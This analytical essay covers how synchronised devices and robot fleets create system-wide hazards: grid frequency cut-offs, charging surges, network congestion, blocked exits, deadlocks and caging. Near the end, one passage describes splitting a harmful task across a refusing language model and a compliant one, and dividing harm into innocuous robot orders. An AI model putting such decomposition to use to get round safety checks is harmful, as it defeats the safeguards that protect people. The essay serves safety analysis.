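At 50.2 hertz the grid has too much power, so disconnecting some solar panels would help. If the surplus were 2 gigawatts and 9 gigawatts of solar power disconnected, the first 2 gigawatts would restore the balance, and losing the other 7 would leave the grid 7 gigawatts short.

Döring notes that the frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006. Both happened at night, when the solar panels were producing no power.

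ENTSO-E simulated how such a shortage could spread. In one run, the grid starts at 50.1 hertz with a low demand of 220 gigawatts and then loses 2 gigawatts of demand, as could happen if the cable exporting power from France to Britain failed. When the frequency reaches 50.2 hertz, small generators producing 6.3 gigawatts disconnect, even with the planned German and Italian repairs complete. The frequency then falls through 49.8, 49.7, 49.6 and 49.5 hertz, and other small generators set to disconnect at those levels remove more than 5 additional gigawatts. At 49 hertz, the grid begins to cut off customers automatically to save the rest of the system.

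When the engineers reduced the first loss to 4.5 gigawatts, the frequency stopped falling just above 49.7 hertz and no customers had to lose power. ENTSO-E therefore recommended that no more than 4.5 gigawatts of output across the entire grid have the 50.2-hertz cut-off, which is in effect a fleet-level limit. It proposed dividing this limit among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any repairs, so that countries that had acted early would not be at a disadvantage.

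#### The retrofit

Germany corrected the rule for new panels first, through a voluntary arrangement in April 2011 and a compulsory one in January 2012. Changing the existing panels was harder. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary from the German forum for network technology, counted about 315,000 systems that needed changing, totaling about 9 gigawatts. Döring gives a total of about 400,000. In July 2012 the government issued an ordinance, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz as *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). It made local grid companies responsible for the work and set deadlines by system size. The first deadline, in August 2013, was for low-voltage systems above 100 kilowatts, and the last, at the end of 2014, was for those above 10 kilowatts.

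The preferred fix replaced the sudden cut-off with a gradual response. Under the German standard for new systems, an inverter reduces its output by 40% for every hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 hertz, 9 gigawatts of solar power would fall by 0.36 gigawatts instead of dropping to zero.

Many older inverters could not respond gradually, so FNN expected about two thirds of the retrofit to rely on a cruder method, in which inverters still cut off suddenly but at different frequencies. The ordinance listed eight values for low-voltage systems, from 50.30 to 51.00 hertz, and eight others, from 50.25 to 50.95 hertz, for inverters with finer settings. Grid companies had to spread the affected power in their region evenly across the cut-off frequencies. If all 9 gigawatts had been divided evenly among the 16 values, each step would have removed about 0.56 gigawatts, well within the reserve. After a cut-off,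 an inverter had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to avoid switching on and off repeatedly.

A technician could not judge the grid's safety by inspecting one of these inverters, because a setting such as 50.60 hertz is dangerous only if most of the others have it too.

The work was slow because most inverters needed a site visit. Remote maintenance was often possible only on systems well above 100 kilowatts. FNN estimated that the work would cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 550 euros per system, and proceed at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month. In August 2014, pv magazine (2014) reported that work on some 90,000 medium-sized systems, due by May, was delayed because it involved so many grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, as were inverters that would have needed replacing.

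By then the ministry had found a similar problem at low frequencies. Wind farms and other small power plants with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, and about 21,000 of them needed new settings. Clean Energy Wire reports that solar inverters across Europe have been required to respond in stages since 2018, and that this has already helped to steady the grid.

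#### What the case means for robots

Engineers found the fault in the German panels before it could cause a blackout, so the size of the potential damage is an estimate. The case is still strong evidence that a sensible rule for one device can create a continent-wide hazard when hundreds of thousands of devices follow it.

A robot company could change such a setting across its whole fleet in one evening with a software update, whereas Germany needed years of site visits. But a faulty update can also give every robot the same bad threshold overnight.

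If all the robots on a crowded circuit stop charging when the voltage sags to the same level, the voltage jumps back up, they all restart, and the cycle repeats. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, cites research in which a brief voltage dip could make enough car chargers cut out to push local voltages unacceptably high. Staggered thresholds or a gradual response would help for the same reasons as in Germany.

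A shared protective threshold has already stopped many vehicles at once. On 9 August 2019, a sudden loss of generation in Britain pushed the grid frequency below 49 hertz, and more than a million customers lost power. Dozens of electric trains of closely related designs shut down to protect their equipment, and many could not move again until a technician reached them. The disruption affected more than 500 rail services. The trains had human drivers, but their protective software acted much like a robot's onboard safety layer.

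### Britain's random delay for car chargers

Britain acted earlier with car chargers than Germany had with solar panels. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require each charge point to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) gives two examples of when many chargers might otherwise switch at once, recovery from a power cut and a change in tariff. The delay also applies to reductions in rate because a sudden drop in demand can destabilise a grid too.

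Every charge point must also be capable of a delay of up to 1,800 seconds, in case a future rule requires it. Owners can cancel the delay when they need to charge immediately. The delay does not apply if another device, such as a smart meter, has already added one, or if the charge point is helping to balance the grid, where a ten-minute delay could be far too long.

The rules cover private charge points under 50 kilowatts for cars and vans, sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022. The guidance treats chargers at most vehicle depots as private, so the delay would probably apply to a depot that charged robotaxis at 11 kilowatts. It would not apply to rapid chargers or warehouse robots' docking stations.

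The delay has the same weakness on a national scale as in the example of 1,000 robots. Sygensys calculates that if Britain has 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035, and 2% of their 7-kilowatt chargers start at once, demand jumps by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. Spread over ten minutes, the increase is a manageable 0.17 to 0.36 gigawatts a minute. But if a cheap tariff attracts 20% of the chargers, demand rises by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts every minute for ten minutes. Lengthening the delay to half an hour would cut the rate of increase to a third but would not lower the peak.

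Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* argues that Britain will need another method as charging grows. Samende and colleagues propose one in which the local network operator would give each company that manages charging a changing allowance of power, based on past demand and the current load on the network. The operator would pay the company to keep its customers' total power use between 40 and 70% of that allowance and to spread their charging more evenly. The paper describes how to build the scheme but reports no measurements of its effect.

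The British government also plans to require a licence, from March 2028, for companies that remotely control household appliances. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) says these companies would have to assess how their instructions could affect the wider electricity system. Of 25 organisations that commented on this duty, 14 agreed with the wording and six disagreed. Some objected that companies cannot be responsible for network conditions they cannot observe. The government replied that it wants companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks.

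This approach assigns the check to someone who can count the devices. But it is meant for domestic-scale appliances, so it would probably not cover a large robotaxi depot.

### Simulations of deliberate surges

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) used models of real power grids to simulate what could happen if someone deliberately coordinated changes in the demand of internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters. In the simulations, these changes caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts.

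Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, which modelled the grid's automatic protections more closely. In their simulations of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, coordinated demand could split the grid into parts or force it to disconnect some customers, but the protections usually prevented a complete blackout. In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Tohid Shekari, Cardenas and Raheem Beyah found that these protections are less dependable against an attacker who has detailed knowledge of the grid.

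The 2019 result probably applies better to an accidental surge from a robot fleet, because an accident is unlikely to happen where and when the grid is weakest. All of this work is simulation, and it concerns far more devices than any robotaxi company operates. Even if the reassuring 2019 result holds, customers who had nothing to do with the surge may lose power, because one of the grid's main protections is to disconnect some customers.

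### When every device reconnects at once

Synchronised demand can also disrupt radio networks. Before a phone or robot can send data over a mobile network, it has to request access from a base station on a random access channel, where devices transmit without coordinating with each other. A typical 4G network provides an opportunity to send these requests every 5 milliseconds, and each device uses the next one to send one of 54 signal patterns, picked at random. If two devices send the same pattern at the same opportunity, both requests usually fail and the devices have to try again.

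When an average of $n$ devices try at each opportunity, the number that get through is about

$$S = n\,e^{-n/54}.$$

| Devices that try per opportunity | Devices that get through |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 11 |
| 31 | 17 |
| 54 | 20 |
| 108 | 15 |
| 162 | 8 |

Beyond 54 devices, adding more reduces the number of successes. Devices that fail try again and add to the load, so the channel can stay jammed after the event that started the rush has passed.

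3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile network standards, tested the effect of many devices connecting at once in a 2011 study of machine-type communications (traffic from devices such as smart meters). Its scenario has up to 30,000 devices in the area of one base station. In the ordinary case, they try to connect at random times over one minute, an average of 2.5 devices at each opportunity the network gives them. In the extreme case, which could follow a power cut, they all try within ten seconds, and the rate rises and then falls over that time. At the peak, about 31 new devices try at each opportunity, while the channel can admit about 20 at best.

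In 3GPP's simulations, every device connected in the ordinary case, and also when 10,000 devices tried to connect within the same ten seconds. In the extreme case, only about 30% connected, because devices gave up after ten attempts.

A robot fleet is unlikely to cause this kind of overload alone, because fleets do not put 30,000 machines in the area of one base station. But a fleet could be affected by one when a power cut makes every phone and meter in a district reconnect.

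#### Letting the base station hold devices back

3GPP examined several remedies, including access class barring. The base station broadcasts a probability $p$ and a waiting time $T$. Each device draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below $p$, the device may try to connect, and otherwise it waits for about $T$ and draws again. The average extra wait is

$$T\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If $T$ is 4 seconds, this is 4 seconds when $p$ is 0.5 and 36 seconds when $p$ is 0.1. A related method, extended access barring, lets the base station temporarily exclude groups of devices that can tolerate delay.

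Each device applies the barring rule to itself, but the base station sets its parameters because it can measure the load from all the devices. Barring is therefore more adaptable than Britain's charging delay, which is ten minutes regardless of how many chargers are waiting.

Robots are hard to group by urgency because a single robot can send both urgent and non-urgent data. A robotaxi can upload yesterday's camera recordings an hour late, but it may also need to ask for help from the middle of a junction. If its operator registers the car as tolerant of delay, the request for help may wait along with the recordings. The network or the robot's software has to separate urgent messages from data that can wait.

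### Backoff and jitter

Devices can also spread out their own retries, usually through exponential backoff, in which a device waits longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, then 4. But if 1,000 robots lose their connection at the same moment and follow the same sequence, they all retry together each time.

Suppose the operator's server accepts 50 robots from each burst of connection attempts and rejects the rest. Connecting all 1,000 takes 20 bursts. If the wait between attempts doubles each time, up to a maximum of 60 seconds, the last robots connect after 14 minutes, although the server is idle for almost all that time. Retrying every second would connect them all in about 20 seconds, but the robots would make 10,500 attempts in that time, and a real server might fail under the load.

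Jitter fixes this by making the wait random. After failure number $k$, each robot waits for a time drawn evenly from

$$\left[0,\ \min(M,\ b\,2^{k})\right],$$

where $b$ is a short starting time and $M$ is the maximum. Once the range reaches 32 seconds, about 31 robots at most arrive in an average second, and the server can accept them all. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, simulated 100 computers competing to update the same data in 2015. Adding jitter to exponential backoff cut the number of calls by more than half.

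Spreading transmissions over time also helps on the radio channel. If 1,000 robots all transmit at the same moment, almost certainly none gets through. If each robot instead picks a random moment within a 20-millisecond window, about ten succeed on the first try. Widening the window to one second raises first-try success to about 91%, and widening it to ten seconds raises it to about 99%.

Retries at different levels of a robot's communication system multiply. If the application, the connection software and the modem each try three times, one message can produce 27 transmissions. Engineers can avoid this by letting only one level retry.

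Jitter also does not add capacity. It would not have prevented San Francisco's remote-assistance backlog, because for hours the cars sent requests faster than staff could answer them. Cruise blamed its 2023 stalls on congested mobile networks, and jitter in the cars' software would not have relieved that congestion if the crowd's phones were causing it.

A power cut can set off the charging surge and the radio surge together. Suppose a central scheduler normally controls when the 1,000 robots on the 4-megawatt connection charge, keeping their total draw below the cap. When the power returns, the robots need the network to reach the scheduler while everything else in the district is reconnecting. If chargers that cannot reach the scheduler start at the full 11 kilowatts, their total draw can exceed the cap just as power is restored. If they do not start, the fleet may stay out of service until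 the network recovers. A safer default is for each charger to wait a random time, then run at 4 kilowatts until the scheduler responds, because 1,000 chargers at that rate draw exactly 4 megawatts.

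## Blocked exits and joint action inside buildings

Robots that stop during a power cut or network failure still take up floor space, and many corridors have little to spare. Suppose a corridor is 2.4 metres wide and each robot is 0.7 metres wide. One robot leaves 1.7 metres free, so there is a gap of at least 0.85 metres on one side or the other, enough for a person to walk through. Two robots side by side leave 1 metre free. If they are evenly spaced, the three gaps are each about 0.33 metres, too narrow to walk through.

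In general, if $k$ robots of width $w$ stand abreast in a corridor of width $W$, the widest gap is at least

$$\frac{W - kw}{k+1},$$

and it is exactly that wide when all the gaps are equal.

The second robot can slow an evacuation much more than the first. A formula in the UK government's *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), the fire guidance for English buildings other than homes, implies that about 80 people a minute can get through each metre of an exit's width. At that rate, 192 people a minute can get through the empty corridor. One robot reduces this to 136, and a second beside it can reduce it to zero.

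### Exit rules and the second robot

American workplaces must keep the way to an exit at least 28 inches (0.71 metres) wide at every point, according to *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a summary by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. In England the minimum depends on how many people may use the route. It is 0.75 metres for up to 60 people, 0.85 metres for up to 110 and 1.05 metres for up to 220.

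Hospitals need wider corridors because staff may have to wheel patients out. HFM Magazine's *A look at CMS K-tag requirements* gives a minimum width of 8 feet (the 2.4 metres in the example) for corridors in new American hospitals. According to NFPA Journal (2013), staff may keep certain wheeled equipment there if it leaves 5 feet (1.5 metres) clear and the fire plan provides for moving it in an emergency.

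| Robots in the 2.4-metre corridor | Widest gap | At least 0.71 m? | At least 1.5 m? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, against a wall | 1.70 m | Yes | Yes |
| One, in the middle | 0.85 m | Yes | No |
| Two, against opposite walls | 1.00 m | Yes | No |
| Two, side by side and evenly spaced | 0.33 m | No | No |

One robot stopped against a wall leaves enough room to meet the hospital rule, but two stopped against opposite walls leave only 1 metre between them, about the width of a hospital bed. A fleet whose robots park at the wall therefore also needs a rule about which wall they use.

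Better sensing would help in some of these cases. A robot that detects another against the far wall could work out the remaining gap and drive on before stopping. It can't do this if a fault stops both robots at the same moment, and it may misjudge the gap. According to *Operational Safety*, part of Omron's manual for its HD-1500 robot, two HD-1500s may not detect each other accurately because each one's laser picks up a recess in the other's side instead of the outer edge.

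Sensors don't help when the robots are in different parts of a building. Designers in England have to allow for a fire that blocks the largest exit. If a floor has four exits, each 0.85 metres wide, they discount one and plan for the other three to serve 330 people. A robot 0.7 metres wide blocks such a doorway. If robots stop in two doorways and fire blocks a third, all 330 people have to leave through an exit meant for 110. A third robot in the last doorway would leave no way out, even if none of the three could see another.

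The rules for wheeled equipment also depend on having people nearby. Healthcare Facilities Today explains that hospital staff generally may not leave food or linen carts unattended in a corridor, because nobody would be assigned to move them in an emergency. A delivery robot is unattended while in use, so rules for carts don't fit it well.

Workplace rules are stricter. The federal regulation in eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes* bars equipment from exit routes "either permanently or temporarily", yet J. J. Keller's *Does OSHA specify a minimum aisle width?* calls blocked exit routes a common violation in warehousing. This is evidence that exits get blocked in real workplaces, but not that robots block them. The case against robot fleets still rests on geometry, and there is no well-known fire in which a fleet trapped anyone.

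### How an obstacle near an exit affects people

A robot may slow people down even when they can get past it. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (Chen, Jiang and Guo, 2018) reports experiments in which 11 people walked towards an exit door through an area 10 metres long and 4 metres wide, while a small robot drove back and forth across their path. The robot's top speed was 0.2 metres per second in some runs and 0.8 in others. It slowed people down more when it moved faster, and its effect was larger when the researchers had asked people to hurry.

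The experiment used only one robot and only three runs for each combination of speeds, and nobody was in a panic. It is decent laboratory evidence that a moving robot delays people, but it does not measure how the delay grows with more robots.

Slowing a crowd down may sometimes help people leave a building. When a crowd pushes towards a narrow door, people get in each other's way and fewer of them get out, which researchers call the faster-is-slower effect. Chen and colleagues hope that a robot could prevent this by holding a crowd to a suitable speed.

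Even a fixed obstacle can help a crowd leave. *Introduction of Frictional and Turning Function for Pedestrian Outflow with an Obstacle* (2009) describes an experiment in a Japanese television studio in which 50 women left through an exit 50 centimetres wide. They got out faster when the researchers put a column 20 centimetres thick in front of the exit, probably because fewer people reached the doorway at the same moment. But a robot 70 centimetres wide in the same place could cover the whole exit, and a robot that stops because of a fault won't be in a position chosen to help people leave.

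### What robots do when an alarm sounds

Stopping is the simplest response to a fire alarm, and it keeps robots from running into people hurrying out. Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* describes a mode in which the company's warehouse robots finish handling their current item, stop, and release their drive brakes so that people can push them. The mode isn't connected to the building's fire alarm, so someone has to activate it in the control software. A robot also enters it automatically after several minutes without a network connection. If a fire takes down the network, all the robots on a floor may stop within a few minutes, wherever they are.

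Other companies want robots to get out of the way first. Omron's *Five considerations for mobile robot safety* says that robots can generally stay in the building but must leave people a clear path to the exits, and that the alarm system should signal the robots. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends a plan that keeps robots from stopping in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers and first-aid equipment. Brian Gerkey, who helped develop the traffic software Open-RMF, said in Robotics 247's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* that robots need to move to the sides of hallways, which works as long as they don't line both sides.

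Fire-safety features for robot fleets may cost extra. Grenzebach, which makes driverless vehicles for factories, offers an optional module that moves them out of areas they must not enter during a fire, according to its *Fire safety is an indispensable part of intralogistics*. Without this module, a fleet may not respond to the alarm.

A robot that obeys an order to stop can also keep a fire door from closing. If it stops under a door that drops from the ceiling, it could let smoke and flames through. The European Patent Office's *Article Transport Facility* (2021) describes a vehicle that detects when part of it is in such a door's path and when the door is coming down, presumably so that it can drive clear.

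But moving is risky too, because the alarm makes all the robots move at once. Suppose a floor has 20 robots and 12 safe places for them to park. Eight robots find no place, and all 20 use the corridors while people are leaving. At half a metre per second, a robot needs 80 seconds to reach a place 40 metres away, more than half of the two and a half minutes that the English exit formula implies for emptying a ground floor.

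RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022) describes a trial at Tampines Regional Library in Singapore, where the library wanted cleaning and shelf-scanning robots to leave the main evacuation paths when the alarm sounded. In simulation, a robot driving along its normal lanes went to the nearest safe place, but a robot halfway through scanning a bookshelf did not go until someone cancelled its task by hand. The tests in the building included five runs in which an alarm went off while a robot was travelling. These runs were a useful check on how one robot responds, but not on how several respond when they are sent to the same parking place.

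Site managers could avoid much of this by never letting robots wait on escape routes. Fewer robots would then have to move when an alarm sounds, and those that stopped on the spot would do less harm.

### Whether people could push the robots aside

People leaving a building might simply push a robot out of the way. Whether they can depends mostly on its brakes.

On a hard, level floor, keeping a robot with free wheels rolling takes a push of roughly 2% of its loaded weight. If the wheels are locked, the robot has to slide, which may take 60%. For a 100-kilogram robot carrying 250 kilograms, that means about 70 newtons with free wheels, the force needed to lift 7 kilograms, and about 2,100 newtons with locked ones. One person can push with perhaps 300 newtons. Omron's HD-1500 weighs roughly two tonnes when fully loaded, so two people could roll it slowly, but sliding it would take about 40.

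Magazino's robots release their brakes in an alarm, but many others lock their wheels when they stop or lose power, so that they can't roll down a ramp. The HD-1500 manual includes a test in which the user pushes the robot and must stop using it if it moves. According to A3, an American automation trade association, a worker has to restart a robot after an emergency stop, so pressing the emergency stop button may leave the robot unable to drive away.

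People also need somewhere to push the robot. In the corridor example, they could open a 1-metre gap by moving the two robots against opposite walls. But most drive wheels roll forwards and backwards, not sideways, so people would have to roll one robot along the corridor first. If other robots have queued behind it, there may be no room.

Pushing a robot aside is a reasonable solution when the robot is light, its wheels turn freely, and the person it blocks is strong enough to move it. It is little help to a person in a wheelchair, or to anyone facing several loaded robots with locked wheels.

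### Four robots in a ring

Robots can get stuck waiting for each other even without a fault or an alarm. For example, suppose four robots each occupy one square of a two-by-two block of warehouse floor. Robot A needs to move clockwise onto B's square, B onto C's, C onto D's, and D onto A's. Each robot may enter only an empty square, so none of them ever moves.

If all four robots moved at once, each would enter its next square just as the robot there left. The rule against collisions forbids this, because every square is occupied when a robot requests entry. Checking the robots in pairs wouldn't reveal the problem. A is waiting for B, but B isn't waiting for A, so no two robots are blocking each other directly.

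In 1971, the computer scientist Edward Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. Removing any one of them is enough to prevent it:

| Condition | In the ring of four | How to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual exclusion | Only one robot fits on a square | Not possible with solid robots |
| Hold and wait | Each robot keeps its square while waiting for the next | Let a robot start only when its whole path is free |
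| No preemption | Nothing makes a robot give up its square | Order one robot to back out |
| Circular wait | The chain of waiting leads back to its start | Always keep one square in the ring empty |

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses narrow warehouse aisles to illustrate three ways traffic software can handle deadlock. Prevention makes each aisle one-way, so robots cannot meet head-on. Avoidance allows travel in both directions but lets only one robot into an aisle at a time. Detection and recovery lets the deadlock happen, then sends one of the robots backwards or along another route.

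One-way aisles make some journeys longer, and a traffic light makes robots wait outside an aisle that looks empty. Recovery adds no delay until it is needed, but then a robot must have space to back into. One-way traffic also doesn't prevent every deadlock, since the four robots in the ring block each other even though they are all going the same way round.

*The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) deals with such rings in a warehouse that robots tour, leaving the tour to reach their goals. The software plans only one step at a time, so once a ring had formed, it would repeat the same four stop commands forever. To prevent this, it looks for rings in every round by following the chain from each robot to the one in its way. If the chain returns to its start, any robots in the ring that were leaving the tour have to rejoin it. The paper argues that this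 rules out collisions and that every item arrives in a finite number of steps.

Searching for a ring of robots, each waiting for the next, requires knowing what every robot is waiting for. Robots could find a ring without a central planner by passing a message along the chain, since a message that returns to its sender shows that the chain is a ring. But A's own sensors detect only that B is standing still, which B would also do if it were about to leave.

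Central software can cause deadlocks of its own. The Singapore team tested Open-RMF overnight in a simulation of four robots driving back and forth through a shared crossing. The robots sometimes deadlocked because the scheduler mishandled cases such as inaccurate estimates from a fleet or replies that arrived out of order. The developers fixed these faults until the robots could run all night.

Deadlock, in which robots block one another so that none can move, is better documented than blocked exits. Amazon's *DeepFleet* paper lists it among the effects of running hundreds of robots together, and engineers can reproduce it on demand in simulation. It usually only delays deliveries, but it becomes dangerous if it happens on an escape route, especially as more robots queue behind the ones that are stuck.

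### Lifts and doors

A doorway poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Two robots that approach it at the same speed from the same distance have equal priority. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) presents a way to decide which goes first without a central controller. Each robot compares the direction of the other's relative motion with the line between them to predict whether they will arrive together. If so, one changes speed by a factor of at least two. For example, if both are 2 metres from the door and moving at 1 metre per second, and one slows to half that speed, it will still be 1 metre away when the other reaches the door.

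This works for robots that only need to pass. A robot that needs a lift or a charger occupies it for minutes, so the others need somewhere to wait. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* gives the example of a robot that can use either of two chargers and another that can use only the second. If the flexible robot takes the second charger, the other has to wait even though the first is free. Software that receives both requests can send the flexible robot to the first charger so that neither waits.

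ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* describes a reservation system for when several robots want the same place. One robot gets the place, and the others go to parking spots until their turn. The parking spots are then a shared resource too. If they are in the lobby outside a lift, robots fill the lobby during a busy hour, possibly in front of the stairs.

People and robots also compete for lifts. When the lift at the Singapore library enters robot mode, it takes the passengers already inside to their floors, cancels calls from the lobbies, and then doesn't respond to any button until the robot has finished. If each robot makes two trips an hour, at two minutes a trip, one robot takes up four minutes of each hour, ten take up 40 minutes, and 15 take up the whole hour. Each trip is permissible, but together they may strand someone who can't use the stairs.

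When the fire alarm sounds, the library's lift leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open. Its controller ignores robots until someone restarts it. Robots on the upper floors can no longer leave by lift, so they need safe places on every floor.

### Enclosing an object or a person

Researchers have also designed robots to block movement on purpose, in a technique called caging. The robots surround an object so closely that it cannot get out between them, a condition that Pereira, Campos and Kumar (2004) call object closure in *Decentralized Algorithms for Multirobot Manipulation via Caging*. The robots then move together and take the object with them. The object may shift about inside the ring, but none of the robots has to grip it, so their positions can be less precise than for grasping.

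Suppose $n$ round robots of width $w$ stand evenly on a circle of radius $R$. The gap between neighbours is

$$2R\sin\frac{\pi}{n} - w.$$

With $R$ at 1 metre and $w$ at 0.7 metres, five robots leave gaps of 0.48 metres, which a person could squeeze through. Six leave gaps of 0.3 metres and form a cage. All six can stand still without touching the person inside, so none of them exceeds its speed or force limits.

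Walls reduce the number of robots needed to enclose people. In the 2.4-metre corridor, two robots side by side at each end enclose everyone between the two pairs, and in a dead end one pair is enough. The robots could be 20 metres from the nearest person and satisfy any distance limit.

Robots can cage an object using simple software. In *Composition of Vector Fields for Multi-Robot Manipulation via Caging* (Fink, Michael and Kumar, 2007), real robots trapped and moved objects using identical programs that combined very simple behaviours and relied only on local information. An inspector who read one robot's program might see nothing alarming, only rules for approaching an object and keeping a certain distance from neighbours.

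This laboratory evidence is about objects, and the claim that a fleet could cage a person is only an inference. An agile adult could climb over a low robot. Accidental caging also seems unlikely in open space, where six robots would have to be in the right positions. In a corridor, two or four would be enough, and a deadlock or an alarm could easily bring that many together.

### Steering a group

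Robots can also move people without surrounding them. In 2014, Daniel Strömbom and colleagues published a model of how one sheepdog controls a whole flock. When the dog comes near, each simulated sheep moves away from it and towards its neighbours. When the dog is far away, the sheep graze and move only a little, at random. The dog switches between two actions. If any sheep is too far from the centre of the flock, the dog goes behind that sheep and drives it back. If the flock is compact, the dog goes behind the whole flock and drives it towards the goal. The flock counts as compact when every sheep is within

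$$r_a N^{2/3}$$

of the centre, where $N$ is the number of sheep and $r_a$ is the distance at which they start to push away from each other. For 27 sheep and an $r_a$ of 2 metres, the limit is 18 metres. The model reproduced the main features of movements that the researchers had recorded from real sheep and a dog.

Chen and colleagues describe similar models for guiding people, in which one robot leads a group by attracting it and others act as shepherds by repelling it. Their own experiment measured part of this effect and found that people turned aside or slowed down as the robot came near. It did not test whether robots could steer people to a chosen place. Unlike sheep, people can also read an exit sign and decide to walk past a robot.

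A fleet could turn people in a bad direction even if nobody intended it. Suppose an alarm sends ten robots down a corridor towards their parking places while people are coming the other way. Each robot slows for people and touches nobody, but the people at the front may turn back, and others may follow them. Nobody appears to have tested this with real robots and people. The same influence could be helpful. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* studies a robot that goes ahead of people in an evacuation and opens doors for them.

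### A harmful task in harmless steps

A person or a faulty planning system could also make a fleet do something that no single robot would be allowed to do, by dividing it into ordinary jobs. Suppose a warehouse has three exits, and three robots each receive an order to leave a pallet at a certain spot for 20 minutes. Each order resembles hundreds of others that day, but together the three pallets block every exit.

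If three steps cause harm only in combination, and each is also part of normal work, a check that considers one step at a time must either approve them all and allow the harm, or refuse one and stop a good deal of normal work. Making the robots' AI models better at recognising dangerous instructions would not help much, because none of these instructions is dangerous by itself.

Safety checks on individual language models can also miss harm that comes from using several together. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that someone could get harmful results by splitting a task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that does not. The strong model received only the parts that were difficult but looked harmless. For robots, this risk is still theoretical, with no known case in service.

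One robot could create this hazard alone by placing all three pallets in turn. But a fleet would finish sooner, and no robot's records would contain more than a third of the task.

Checking the result of the robots' combined actions is more promising than checking each instruction. Before approving a delivery, software with a map of the whole floor could count the exits that would remain clear. It would refuse any pallet that would leave too few, whether the orders came from an attacker, a planning error or three unrelated customers. Clear exits are easy to count, but someone has to specify each harm in advance, and a fleet could do damage in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

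## How limits on a whole fleet can be set and enforced

Specifying a harm in advance requires choosing a quantity to measure and a value it must not pass. A fleet-level limit applies to a quantity measured across the whole fleet, such as the number of robots in a loading bay. The values below are illustrative and do not come from any standard.

| Hazard | Quantity to limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
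| Crowding | Robots in an area, including those on their way | 10 in a loading bay of 60 square metres |
| Blocked roads | Vehicles stopped in traffic lanes, per kilometre of lane | 5 on a three-lane road |
| Blocked exits | Exits that remain clear on each floor | At least 3 of 4 |
| Electrical overload | Total draw in megawatts | 4 megawatts |
| Electrical surge | Change in draw, in megawatts per minute | 1 megawatt per minute |
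| Overloaded remote assistance | Open requests per staff member on duty | 4 |
| A faulty or mistaken command | Share of the fleet that one command may reach at once | 1%, then 10%, then all |

An operator can refuse to let a robot enter a bay or start charging. But cars stall or need help without the operator's approval, so the operator can limit the number of stopped cars and open help requests only indirectly, mainly by limiting the number of cars in an area.

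### Four ways to enforce a limit

| Method | Information it needs while running | What it guarantees | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central check before each assignment | Every robot's position and plans | The limit holds if the forecast is right | Robots run late, break down or belong to another company |
| Reservations or tokens for space | Which robots hold permits | No more robots inside than there are permits | Robots queue outside, or a permit expires too soon |
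| Fixed local budgets | None | The total holds while the number of robots stays the same | Capacity goes unused, and new robots break the limit |
| Random delays | None | A gradual change on average | The total still exceeds capacity if each job outlasts the delay |

A central check is the most flexible of these because it can test anything that software can calculate, including how many exits a delivery would leave clear. It has to count robots on their way as well as those already there. Suppose a dock holds ten robots and is five minutes' drive away, and the fleet manager assigns one robot to it every ten seconds. A check that counts only robots at the dock would approve 30 before the first one arrives.

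Robots can arrive late and bunch up even when the count is correct. Permits can prevent this bunching because each robot has to obtain one at the entrance, whatever happened on the way.

### A zone for ten robots

Suppose a warehouse zone admits ten robots, and each must hold a timed permit to be inside. The expiry time ensures that a robot that loses contact does not have permission to stay indefinitely, but the permit has to last long enough for the robot to get out. If $t_e$ is the longest time between the grant and the robot's entry, $\ell$ is the length of its path through the zone, $v$ is its slowest likely speed and $m$ is a margin for stops and clock errors, the permit must last at least

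$$T = t_e + \frac{\ell}{v} + m.$$

A robot that slows to half a metre per second near people needs 120 seconds to travel a 60-metre path. Allowing 10 seconds to reach the entrance and a 20-second margin, the permit should last 150 seconds.

An operator might prefer 45-second permits that the fleet manager keeps renewing, which work well while the network is running. If the network fails just after a robot enters the zone at 1 metre per second, the robot travels 45 metres into the zone before its permit expires. If robots must stop when their permits expire, up to ten of them stop inside and cannot receive new permits until the network recovers.

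Some robots work in the zone instead of just crossing it. Their permits do not have to cover the whole job, but a robot should start to leave when its permit has only enough time left for it to get out.

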